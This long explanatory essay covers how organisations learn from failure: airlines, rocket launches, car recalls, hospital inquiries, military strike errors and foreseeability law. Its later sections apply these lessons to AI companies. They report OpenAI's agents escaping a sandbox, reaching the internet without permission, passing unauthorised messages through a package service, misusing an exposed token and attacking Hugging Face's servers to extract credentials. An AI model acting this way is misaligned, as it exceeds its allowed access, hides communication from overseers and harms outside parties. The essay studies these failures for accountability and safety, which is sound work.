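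The study does not test a practice directly, though, because an airline cannot decide to have more varied accidents. The researchers took the causes from the National Transportation Safety Board's reports, and a long list of causes may reflect a thorough investigation as well as a complicated accident. If thoroughness explains part of the result, that supports investigating accidents in depth, but the data cannot separate thoroughness from complexity. Pilots may also have learned more from the varied accidents themselves, without any change in how managers assigned blame.

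### Rockets and a statistical trap

Rocket launches fail often and publicly enough to be useful for studying failure. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) concluded that organisations learn more from failed launches than from successful ones. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, Madsen and Desai reviewed more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. They estimated that after a year an organisation still had 89% of what it had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what it had learned from a success. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, about 70% of the lessons from failure and 4% of the lessons from success would remain after three years.

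NASA's handling of two space shuttle launches shows how much the response to a fault can depend on the outcome. In 2002 foam insulation broke off Atlantis during launch and damaged a rocket booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little follow-up, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). In January 2003 foam broke off Columbia, and NASA lost the shuttle and its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

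The statistics behind the wider claim are open to doubt, although the story is persuasive. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a paper on the methods used in this research, shows that the standard test can find learning in random data. The researchers simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results, and tested whether the running totals of past successes and failures predicted the next result. Past failures appeared to make later attempts safer, even though the simulation involved no learning.

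This result comes from the way the test counts past successes and failures. For example, the attempts after the second failure, up to and including the third, are always a run of successes ending in one failure, so the failure always comes when the total of past successes is at its highest for that stretch. Past successes therefore seem to make failure more likely, and past failures seem instructive by comparison. The running totals also distort the usual calculation of statistical significance. In the simulated data, a result that should arise by chance 5% of the time turned up closer to half the time.

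The critique cites the rocket and airline studies as examples of similar methods, without claiming to refute either. The rocket study is more open to the criticism because it used running totals of successes and failures, which cause the problem. In the airline study, Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the previous three years, which is close to what the critique recommends, and their main result concerns the variety of causes. The 89% and 34% figures need particular caution because they come from a more elaborate version of the rocket model.

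The same critique applied a corrected method to more than 111,000 American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011 and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. When a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die that quickly, by nearly 0.8 percentage points on a base of a little over 1%. The next transplant came about nine days later on average, which is hardly enough time for a hospital to investigate a death and replace faulty equipment. But the researchers also found no improvement when they looked back over the previous ten transplants, typically about three months of work.

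### Near misses that look harmless

Near misses offer the same lessons as disasters without the deaths, provided that someone recognises the near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) uses data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to find out which near misses airlines learn from. It compares each airline with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between airlines, such as the climate they fly in.

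Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning. According to Georgetown, a near miss led to improvement when it belonged to a recognised category that people already knew had caused accidents.

The Enterprise's *BYU study* lists events that airlines tend to overlook, including software trouble in cockpit displays, false alarms and the incapacitation of a crew member. False alarms can be dangerous when a crew has to pick out the real alarm from several others, as the 737 MAX pilots had to.

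Success can also make a dangerous habit look safe. In March 2000 the pilots of a Southwest Boeing 737 made a steep, fast approach to the runway at Burbank, California. Such approaches had worked before, but this time the plane ran off the end of the runway, broke through a metal blast fence and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators concluded that a longer runway would probably have prevented the accident, and the same landing might then have been counted as a success.

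The finding about harmless-looking near misses has a hard-to-avoid weakness. Staff are least likely to report events that nobody thinks are dangerous, so the records of these events are probably the least complete, which makes any learning harder to detect. Even so, airlines are unlikely to have improved after events they had not noticed.

### Do companies learn more from recalls they choose?

Carmakers had fewer forced recalls after voluntary recalls than after forced ones, according to *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004), which examined every recall by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. The paper tested whether companies investigate a fault more seriously when they admit it voluntarily, or whether they need the shock of being forced by a regulator. It attributes the result at least partly to shallower learning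 after forced recalls, and found that the effect differed between carmakers with broad and narrow product ranges.

The study measured learning by counting later forced recalls, but a carmaker that gets into the habit of recalling cars early will leave the regulator fewer recalls to force, even if its cars are no safer. Better-run companies may also both volunteer recalls sooner and build better cars. The study is reasonable evidence that voluntary disclosure goes with good behaviour later, but weaker evidence that it prevents injuries.

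Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) came closer to measuring harm in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*. They followed 27 car brands from 1995 to 2011 and counted injuries from accidents involving vehicle faults. An increase of one standard deviation in the size of a brand's recalls was followed by roughly four to seven fewer injuries per million cars sold, compared with an average of about 70. Owners also reported fewer defects in the brand's new cars, including models the recall had not covered, so the companies seem to have done more than repair the recalled cars.

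A typical recall would be followed by a much smaller drop in injuries, because one standard deviation is about four times a brand's annual sales. A few enormous recalls make it that large, whereas the average brand recalled 88% as many cars in a year as it had sold the year before. The researchers also did not separate voluntary from forced recalls, so their results cannot settle the question that Haunschild and Rhee raised.

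Kalaignanam and colleagues also found that reliability improved more after a large recall at brands whose models shared more parts, factories and designs, presumably because one correction reached several models. Brands with a high reputation for quality improved less. The researchers suggest that a good reputation protects a company from criticism and so gives it less reason to change.

### How publicity changes behaviour

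Publishing results can lead an organisation to improve its work or only its published figures. A surgeon whose patients' death rate is public can lower it by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. A robotaxi company that regulators judge on crashes per mile could lower its rate by driving extra miles on quiet roads. A fair score has to adjust for how sick the patients were or how difficult the roads were, but the surgeon or the company usually controls the data needed for this.

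Companies may also time their announcements. Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together* reports on an analysis of 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013, 73% of which came in clusters. This suggests that some carmakers wait until a rival has announced a recall so that their own attracts less attention. Some clusters have an innocent explanation, since carmakers often buy the same part from the same supplier. But if a company delays a recall to avoid bad publicity, people keep driving defective cars.

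News coverage seems to affect the decisions managers are free to make. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) found effects on voluntary recalls for severe defects, but none on forced recalls or on voluntary recalls for minor defects. But public pressure may not always lead to more openness. In a review of research on recalls, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) say that pressure could just as plausibly lead managers to suppress recalls, to avoid looking incompetent, as to recall more products.

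### Hospital inquiries that end with a reminder

Hospitals have a formal method of learning from serious harm, called root cause analysis. A team interviews the people involved, works out what contributed to the event and proposes remedies. Since 1997, the main accreditor of American hospitals has required these analyses after the most serious events.

Between 2001 and 2008, a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York state carried out 302 such inquiries. In 106 cases the team proposed remedies, nearly five per case on average. The most common were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reminders of an existing policy (15.2%). After a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, investigators found that the policy for counting sponges was sound and that human error had played a part. They proposed emphasising the policy again at staff meetings.

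Safety engineers generally rank remedies by how little they depend on people's memory. The best remedy removes the hazard, the next best puts up a physical barrier, and the weakest warns people. A sponge that sets off a detector would protect a patient even if a nurse miscounted, but a reminder works only while people remember it. The hospital held an inquiry each time it found an object left inside a patient, but it kept finding them throughout the eight years.

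The weak remedies may not have caused the repeats. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year by the time researchers examined its records, and a few retained objects might occur even with excellent precautions. Nobody compared it with a similar hospital that had chosen stronger remedies. But weak remedies are common elsewhere too. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on local healthcare investigations, found that less than 7% of the recommendations could count as strong or aimed at the system, such as standardising equipment or simplifying a process.

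Weak remedies are often easier to carry out. A hospital team can arrange a training session next week, but it often lacks the money or authority to redesign a scanner or change staffing. An inquiry can therefore recommend training even after correctly identifying equipment design or staffing as the cause.

### Telling patients what went wrong

In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began looking for its own medical errors, telling patients about them and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007. New claims and lawsuits became less frequent, the health system settled claims faster, and its liability costs fell. Its spending on legal defence fell by 61%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Early action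 on medical errors cuts claims, costs* (2010).

According to Medical Economics' *Medical error disclosure program cuts costs, claims*, a later study of Michigan's gastroenterology department covered 650,855 patient encounters. There were 38 claims before the programme and 28 afterwards, although the later period had far more encounters. The rate fell by 57%, from about 16 claims per 100,000 encounters to about 7. The average liability per claim fell by about half, from $167,309 to $81,107.

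Admitting mistakes did not bring Michigan the surge in lawsuits that lawyers commonly fear. But the researchers had no comparison hospital, and Kachalia told the Gazette that several factors may have contributed to the decline. In gastroenterology, patients from the later years may also have had less time to make a claim.

The bigger limitation is that the studies counted claims and costs rather than injured patients. A patient who receives an explanation and a fair offer may not sue, even if the hospital changes nothing and injures the next patient in the same way. Disclosure could make care safer by forcing the hospital to find out what happened, and a programme that looks for errors has a good chance of making care safer, but the Michigan figures do not show that it did. There is a strong case for telling victims the truth even if it does not prevent accidents.

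### What the better cases share

Four conditions recur in this evidence, though no study has tested all of them together.

A report has to reach someone who can change the design. NASA warned Los Angeles airport about its taxiway markings, which the airport could repaint. Before the first 737 MAX crash, the Lion Air captain's report went to an engineer who could not rewrite Boeing's software. At OpenAI, staff did not pass early warnings to the people who could have acted on them.

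Investigators also have to keep looking for causes after they find the last human error. The airline that connected its icy wings with its missing engine covers could address the pressure behind both, while the hospital that stopped at the miscounted sponge could only ask people to count better. This condition has the best statistical support of the four, but the support is indirect because it comes from the variety of causes in the airline data.

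Someone then has to follow up on the remedy. *Analysis of incident reports in information systems for patient safety management* found that most records did not specify what staff had done after the incident, so nobody can use them to calculate how many recommendations a hospital adopted or tell whether they worked. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* includes a table that links each cause to an action and each action to a measure of its results. The Pentagon planned a shared database of civilian harm that could have served a similar purpose, but later stopped funding it.

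Tracking whether safety recommendations are adopted has to cover regulators as well as operators. After the death in Tempe, the board asked NHTSA for safety assessments, which were meant to protect people from every other company's self-driving cars. An adoption rate that counted only Uber's changes would have missed that request.

Finally, other organisations have to be able to read the findings, since airlines improved after accidents that happened to their competitors. The largest carriers, which gained nothing from the variety of their own accidents, improved as the industry flew more miles. They may have learned from others or benefited from better aircraft and stricter rules. Organisations with access to a warning may still not act on it. Investigators of the Air France Concorde crash in 2000 found that British Airways had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995,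 and that Air France had not made them.

### How far this applies to AI companies

Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one crash can protect passengers for a long time. AI companies replace their models every few months. Kalaignanam and colleagues checked whether cars were more reliable about a year after a recall and whether there were fewer injuries a year after that. By then, an AI company might have retired both the model that caused an incident and its replacement.

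A fix made outside the model is therefore more likely to carry over to the next one. If a company trains one model not to attack outside websites, it may have to repeat the training and testing for the next model. If it blocks network access by default, the same barrier will contain later models unless they are better at getting out. The safety engineers' ranking would put a sandbox near physical guards, and an instruction telling an agent to stay within its limits near reminders at staff meetings.

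AI companies can repeat a test many times, which gives them one large advantage. If a fault makes an agent attack an outsider in one run out of 50,000, and the company's fix does nothing, the chance of seeing no attacks in 150,000 further runs is about 5%. A clean result would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate had fallen. Anthropic searched almost 150,000 old test runs in July 2026. US airlines in the 1980s and 1990s had a fatal accident about once in three million flights, so an airline would have needed about nine million flights for equally strong evidence.

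The comparison assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the agent behaves the same way in both, but neither is certain. Many of the attacks on Hugging Face came from agents struggling with tasks that no model had solved, so tests with easier tasks might never have triggered such attacks.

The finding about near misses is less encouraging. Airlines learned from the kinds of close call that decades of accidents had already shown to be dangerous. AI companies have had only a few serious incidents, so much of what their agents do wrong will look odd rather than dangerous. OpenAI's agents were exchanging unauthorised messages in May 2026, about two months before the break-in. An engineer who had never seen such messages lead to an attack could easily have treated them as a curiosity.

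Building many products on one model could help or hurt. Car brands with shared parts gained more from a large recall, and a company that corrects one model can correct every product built on it within hours. Until it does, all of those products have the same fault. Outside research is also harder because only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, too few for the kind of statistics Haunschild and Sullivan used to compare 310 airlines.

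Researchers also could not repeat the airline study with today's AI incident databases. A rise in entries may reflect more press attention as easily as more harm, and the entries rarely give enough detail to classify incidents by cause. AI companies also do not routinely publish how many runs their agents complete. A regulator could make such a study possible by requiring companies to report, for each incident, the cause, the remedy, and the number of comparable runs before and after the remedy.

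## Honest mistake: how errors in military strikes are excused

A military inquiry can stop once it finds that an officer sincerely believed a school was a barracks, just as the hospital's inquiry into the sponge left inside a patient stopped once it had identified the person who miscounted. It may be accurate to call the officer's belief an honest mistake, but that doesn't settle whether he should have known better, or whether anyone had given him a way to check.

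As far as is publicly known, people approved all three of the American attacks discussed here. A crewed gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and a remotely piloted drone hit a family's car in Kabul in 2021. Cruise missiles, which fly themselves to coordinates that people have set, struck a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Minab is the only one of the three attacks in which the press has reported a role for AI.

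### What an attacker has to check

The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the general duty of precaution as customary law, according to Kumar (2026) in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* Kumar works for Human Rights Watch, which has called for prosecutions over the Minab attack where appropriate.

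What counts as feasible depends on the time, resources and danger involved. A crew under fire may have only seconds to decide. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) points out that the planners of the Minab strike had much longer, because it came on the first day of a war that followed a long military build-up.

If the attacker was wrong about the facts, lawyers judge the decision by what the attacker could have known at the time. The classic case is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, though they never came in the strength he feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary, given the facts as they appeared to him.

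Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, applies this principle to Minab but pairs it with a second one, that attackers must gather as much relevant information as they can beforehand. The two are hard to combine because an officer can't fairly be blamed for ignoring a file he never saw, even though somebody decided which files he would see.

### Sincere belief and reasonable belief

If an officer attacks a building because a database lists it as military, and it turns out to be a school, the legal result depends on what the officer believed and how he came to believe it.

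| The officer's state of mind | Was the strike lawful? | Was it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| He believed the entry after making every feasible check | Yes, in the American view; others say that hitting a civilian building breaks the rule regardless | No |
| He believed it but carelessly failed to check | No, on most accounts | Generally not |
| He knew the entry might well be wrong and attacked anyway | No | Disputed |
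| He knew it was a school in ordinary use | No | Yes |

The first dispute is over the top two rows. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires people to tell lawful from unlawful targets in good faith, based on the information available to them. On its own, that requirement could excuse a belief that was merely sincere. But Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* interprets the American standard as also requiring the belief to be reasonable, so a sincere but negligent belief may reduce the officer's guilt without making the strike lawful. Under the manual, poor military judgment alone does not show a failure to take precautions. Since 2023, the manual has also required people to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, which makes an unexamined belief harder to excuse.

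Lawyers disagree more sharply about the third row. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that a person can commit a war crime intentionally or recklessly, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 2003 that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". The American military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. Just Security reaches a similar conclusion from the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court and normally requires intent and knowledge. In April 2026, more than 100 international law experts in the United States signed a statement saying that the Minab strike probably broke the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

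A government can be responsible even if no individual committed a crime, so an inquiry that finds no criminal intent doesn't settle whether the government is responsible. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, failing to take feasible precautions breaks the law of war but isn't automatically a war crime, and a state that breaks that law owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The US military's condolence payments don't fulfill this duty, because they aren't meant to meet international standards of compensation.

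### Kunduz: a breach of the law, but no crime

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for a government building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early without a full briefing. When the coordinates led them to an empty field, they picked out the hospital because it seemed to match a description of the target.

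The charity had given the US military the hospital's location, and the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew didn't have the list on board. They sent their target's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

President Obama telephoned the charity to express regret. In April 2016 Central Command published a long, redacted report. The military disciplined about 16 people, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. The investigators accepted that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. In the passage Kumar quotes, the military declined to call this a war crime because it typically reserves that label for "intentional acts".

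The military treated intent as decisive and so avoided the harder question of whether anyone had knowingly taken an unjustified risk, for example by letting a gunship hunt for a target in a city without its no-strike list. Doctors Without Borders wanted an international commission to investigate, but the United States did not agree to one. Still, the published report showed outsiders that the crew's mistaken belief followed failures in briefing, equipment and headquarters checks, and it conceded that the law had been broken.

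### Kabul: an honest mistake

On 29 August 2021, a US drone team followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the team had intelligence about another attack using a similar car. They took the driver's stops, and the containers he loaded, as preparations for a bombing, and fired a missile at the car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

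General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called it a "righteous strike" three days later. Reporters from The New York Times then reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security cameras and interviews. On 17 September, 19 days after the attack, the head of Central Command admitted that the strike was a mistake and had killed ten civilians.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case and called it an honest mistake. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). Video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought people watching in real time could easily have missed it. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to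 punish nobody.

Of the three cases, Kabul is the one where the people involved have the strongest excuse. They feared an imminent attack, and if they had been right about the car, waiting could have led to deaths. But confirmation bias is a familiar problem, and an organisation that expects it can assign someone to argue that the driver is innocent. Said recommended such a check, and the Pentagon's 2022 plan later included one. His verdict on the team didn't settle whether the military should already have had one. The full review stayed classified, so outsiders could not test his reasoning.

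An honest mistake about the target also cannot excuse what officials said afterwards. The New York Times later obtained documents showing that, within minutes of the strike, military analysts suspected it had killed civilians.

### Minab: an old entry in a database

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The reported death toll ranges from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor gave the lowest figure, which included 120 schoolchildren. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Airwars (2026) also lists at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reported. The UN and Airwars figures agree closely and are probably the safest to use.

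The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that a wall was built between the school and the base in 2016. By 2026 the school had blue and pink walls, a painted sports field, its own public entrances and years of material online. According to the preliminary military finding that The New York Times reported on 11 March, Central Command officers had set the coordinates using old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the building as part of the base.

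The missiles therefore seem to have gone where people aimed them. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the UN mission rejected the idea that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base next door, and found that the US intentionally targeted the building. That finding does not establish that anyone knew it was a school. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, explains that the mission found the war crime of an indiscriminate attack based on a reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks it could have argued its case more convincingly.

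Boothby adds that Iran appears to have broken its duty to protect civilians by putting a school so close to a military compound. That may make Iran partly responsible for the danger, but the attackers still had to check which building was which.

### The note and the warnings

Two leaked accounts of what the military already knew have different legal implications. According to the first, the military held a note that identified the building as a school, but in a system that didn't connect to the one officers used for targeting. The Decoder traces the failure to ageing target databases and a delayed replacement. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about these flaws, a spokesperson referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

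If that account is complete, the officers may well have sincerely believed they were attacking a naval base, and only the organisation had the information to correct them.

The second account is worse for the individuals. Three sources told CNN that the software used to develop targets contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Someone who sees such a warning knows that the intelligence may be wrong, so attacking anyway could be reckless, depending on how specific the warning was. An officer would learn much less from an alert that appeared on every file older than a few years than from one specific to this file.

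Just Security describes three missile impacts, although Airwars gives only "at least two". After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. If someone could see the results of the first impact in time to stop the others, an honest mistake about the target would not excuse the whole attack. If planners had set all the missiles in advance with no pause to reassess, investigators should ask whether that was necessary.

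### What the software did

Officials initially told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake in wartime. By September, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with outdated intelligence and satellite images, and cuts to civilian harm staff (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

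Headlines like that one overstate the reporting. The Pentagon has not published a finding that blames AI, and AI was one of several causes in the leaked account. The system is Maven, which Palantir now supplies. It helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

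Both explanations could be true. Just Security suggests that Maven or a similar tool may have taken in the old entry and passed it on with "a false aura of analytical confidence". In that case, a person made the original error by failing to update the entry, and the software made others less likely to question it. Investigators could test this by checking whether the screen showed the entry's age, whether anyone opened a recent image of the building, and how long the review took.

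Software might also have prevented the strike. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps, and a person to review any mismatch. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says that militaries rarely ask for such features. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing methods can speed up those errors.

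### Nine months without published findings

President Trump first blamed Iran for the attack, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and later said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. In July he dismissed evidence of American responsibility as "AI" (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*). Other senior officials said that the United States would never deliberately target a school, which denies intent but doesn't address whether anyone checked the building.

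A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry, which gave it some independence from the people involved, but Central Command could still influence when it ended. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress said the general had submitted a first version in April and the command had held it since. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July an official told the press that the delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved many layers.

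*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from October that top Pentagon officials intended to withhold the inquiry's findings until after the November elections. Such an inquiry could reasonably take months, but its difficulty would not explain that choice of date. Bloomberg had also found that Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. The elections took place on 3 November, and the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

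The closest thing to an official admission is Cooper's use of the word "correlated" to link the attack to American strikes. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) points out that the mission cannot bring criminal cases. The public therefore depends on leaks from people whose motives it can't judge, some of whom may want to blame the software or another agency.

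### When every individual acted honestly

In one possible account of the Minab strike, nobody acted unreasonably. An analyst correctly records a building as part of a naval base. Years later the building becomes a school, but nobody is responsible for rechecking the entry. A targeting officer trusts the agency's entry, a military lawyer reviews the officer's file, and a commander approves the target after the lawyer clears it. The lawyer's review adds little protection because it relies on the same outdated entry. Just Security calls this a systemic rather than an individual failure.

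An error that each officer rarely makes can still be almost certain to happen somewhere in the organisation. Suppose one target file in 500 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. An officer who trusts a file will be right 99.8% of the time, but the 13,000 targets struck in the first month would include about 26 such buildings. A commander who plans strikes on that scale without measuring the error rate can sincerely say that he did not expect to hit this particular school, even though he had every reason to expect that some strikes would hit the wrong building.

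Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor and former Pentagon adviser, and Azmat Khan of Columbia University make a similar argument about real strikes. According to Kumar, they find that "mistakes" often result from identifiable and predictable failures in the system. Outdated target data was already a known danger because the US had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after reportedly using an old map.

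Organisations, too, can only do what is feasible, and no military can recheck every building every day. But if a recheck takes an analyst an hour, 25 analysts could recheck 1,000 fixed targets in a 40-hour week. With a long build-up before the war, that seems feasible. Some lawyers also argue that the duty to gather information extends to senior commanders, because they can order new imagery or fix a database when a junior officer can't. On that view, the more convincingly junior officers show that they couldn't have known, the more the inquiry should look at their superiors.

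### The military's best answer

Armed forces have a serious reason not to punish good-faith errors. Commanders have to act on incomplete information, and waiting can also kill people. If officers could go to prison for a wrong decision but never for a delayed one, they would tend to delay, or pass decisions up to people who know less about the situation. Hindsight makes this worse, because a detail such as the child in the Kabul video looks obvious to someone who already knows the outcome.

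Fear of punishment could also keep witnesses from speaking, which is the worry behind aviation's no-blame rule. Only the analysts and crews can explain why a warning seemed routine or why nobody opened a newer image. Boothby accepts that investigators may have to pause an inquiry when they find signs of an offence, to avoid prejudicing the criminal case.

This is a good argument for sparing people who made ordinary errors under pressure. It does not cover someone who knowingly ignored a specific warning, and a just culture would not protect that person either. It also fits Minab less well than Kabul, because the target in Minab was a fixed building and planners preparing for the first day of a war had time to check it.

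It also doesn't explain why the findings should stay secret or why the families should go without reparation. The military could publish the causes without naming junior staff, as safety boards do, and the government could pay compensation without charging anyone. After the Kunduz strike, the military published a detailed report without bringing criminal charges. The Minab witnesses who described the ignored warnings spoke to reporters anonymously, which suggests that withholding the report has not made them feel safe to speak openly.

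For cases between an ordinary slip and a war crime, Just Security proposes charging service members with dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code. Prosecutors would have to show that someone knew, or should have known, of a duty and willfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that the person meant to hit a school. This is more realistic than a war crimes trial. But the easiest duty to assign to a named person may be updating one database entry. A court-martial could then convict an analyst without requiring any explanation from the people who put off replacing the database or set the pace of the strikes.

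## Foreseeability: when the law accepts that harm could not be predicted

An officer who trusted an out-of-date database can say that he did not expect to hit a school. A company whose AI agents attack a stranger can go further and say that nobody could have expected it. Written out, the defence runs:

1. Nobody could have predicted what the machine did.
2. Nobody can guard against what they cannot predict.
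3. Nobody has to answer for harm they could not guard against.

If all three statements are true, nobody has to answer for the harm. But the argument works only if what nobody could predict is also what nobody could guard against. Defenders usually support the first statement by describing the machine's exact act. That act was often impossible to predict, but precautions might still have helped.

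### What has to be foreseeable

The delivery robot company could not have predicted that its robot would roll out of that particular driveway at dusk and break a cyclist's wrist. It could easily have predicted this kind of harm, since a robot that crosses driveways will eventually hit someone. It could also have predicted that a safeguard would fail, because every camera misses things in some light.

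People often guard against acts they have not predicted. A fence around a building site keeps children out whatever game they are playing, and a robot limited to walking pace does less damage even in collisions that nobody foresaw. AI developers put agents in sandboxes because they cannot list everything an agent might try.

Under the law of negligence, people who cause harm by failing to take reasonable care generally have to pay for it only if they could have foreseen that kind of harm. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled in 1961 that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire damage. They should have expected the oil to foul the wharf, but the trial judge had found that they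 could not reasonably have known it would burn on water.

The House of Lords reached the opposite result in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh had gone for a tea break, leaving an open manhole under a canvas tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. He won because anybody could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable.

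Whether harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a cement cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction threw out liquid that burned a man standing nearby. The English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger from a splash, and the man lost his case, although he had been burned like the boy in Edinburgh.

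Foreseeability depends as much on the evidence presented as on how the harm is described. The owners of two ships damaged in the *Wagon Mound* fire brought their own case, and in 1966 the Privy Council held that the fire was foreseeable and found for them. The evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small but real risk of fire, and that stopping the spill would have cost nothing. The same fire had been held unforeseeable in the earlier case, where the wharf's owner had little reason to argue otherwise because its own men had carried on welding above the oil.

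California's courts also look at the general type of harm when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the state's Supreme Court explained that judges should ask whether the category of careless conduct involved is likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen is in its own technical report. Much of it concerns Artifactory, a service that supplied the agents with software packages and was one of the few things they could reach from inside the sandbox.

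| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission | It took no action to shut the agents down |
| 27 June | Agents in the hacking test were scanning the internal network and using Artifactory to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
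| 5 July | After heavy agent activity had knocked Artifactory out, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | It took the service offline, cancelled credentials and blocked the weak points it had found |
| 7 July | No new warning | It resumed the hacking tests |

There were earlier signs too, though OpenAI probably pieced most of them together afterwards. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. On 13 May, an agent searched Hugging Face for the same file, using an access token accidentally exposed online. These events show how the problem grew, but they count as warnings only if someone at OpenAI saw them at the time or should have.

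Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the exact attack, in which agents published a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal their own credentials. But it was reasonable to expect the sandbox to fail again. By 5 July, the company had seen agents get onto the internet without permission and had found a serious compromise of the service meant to limit their access.

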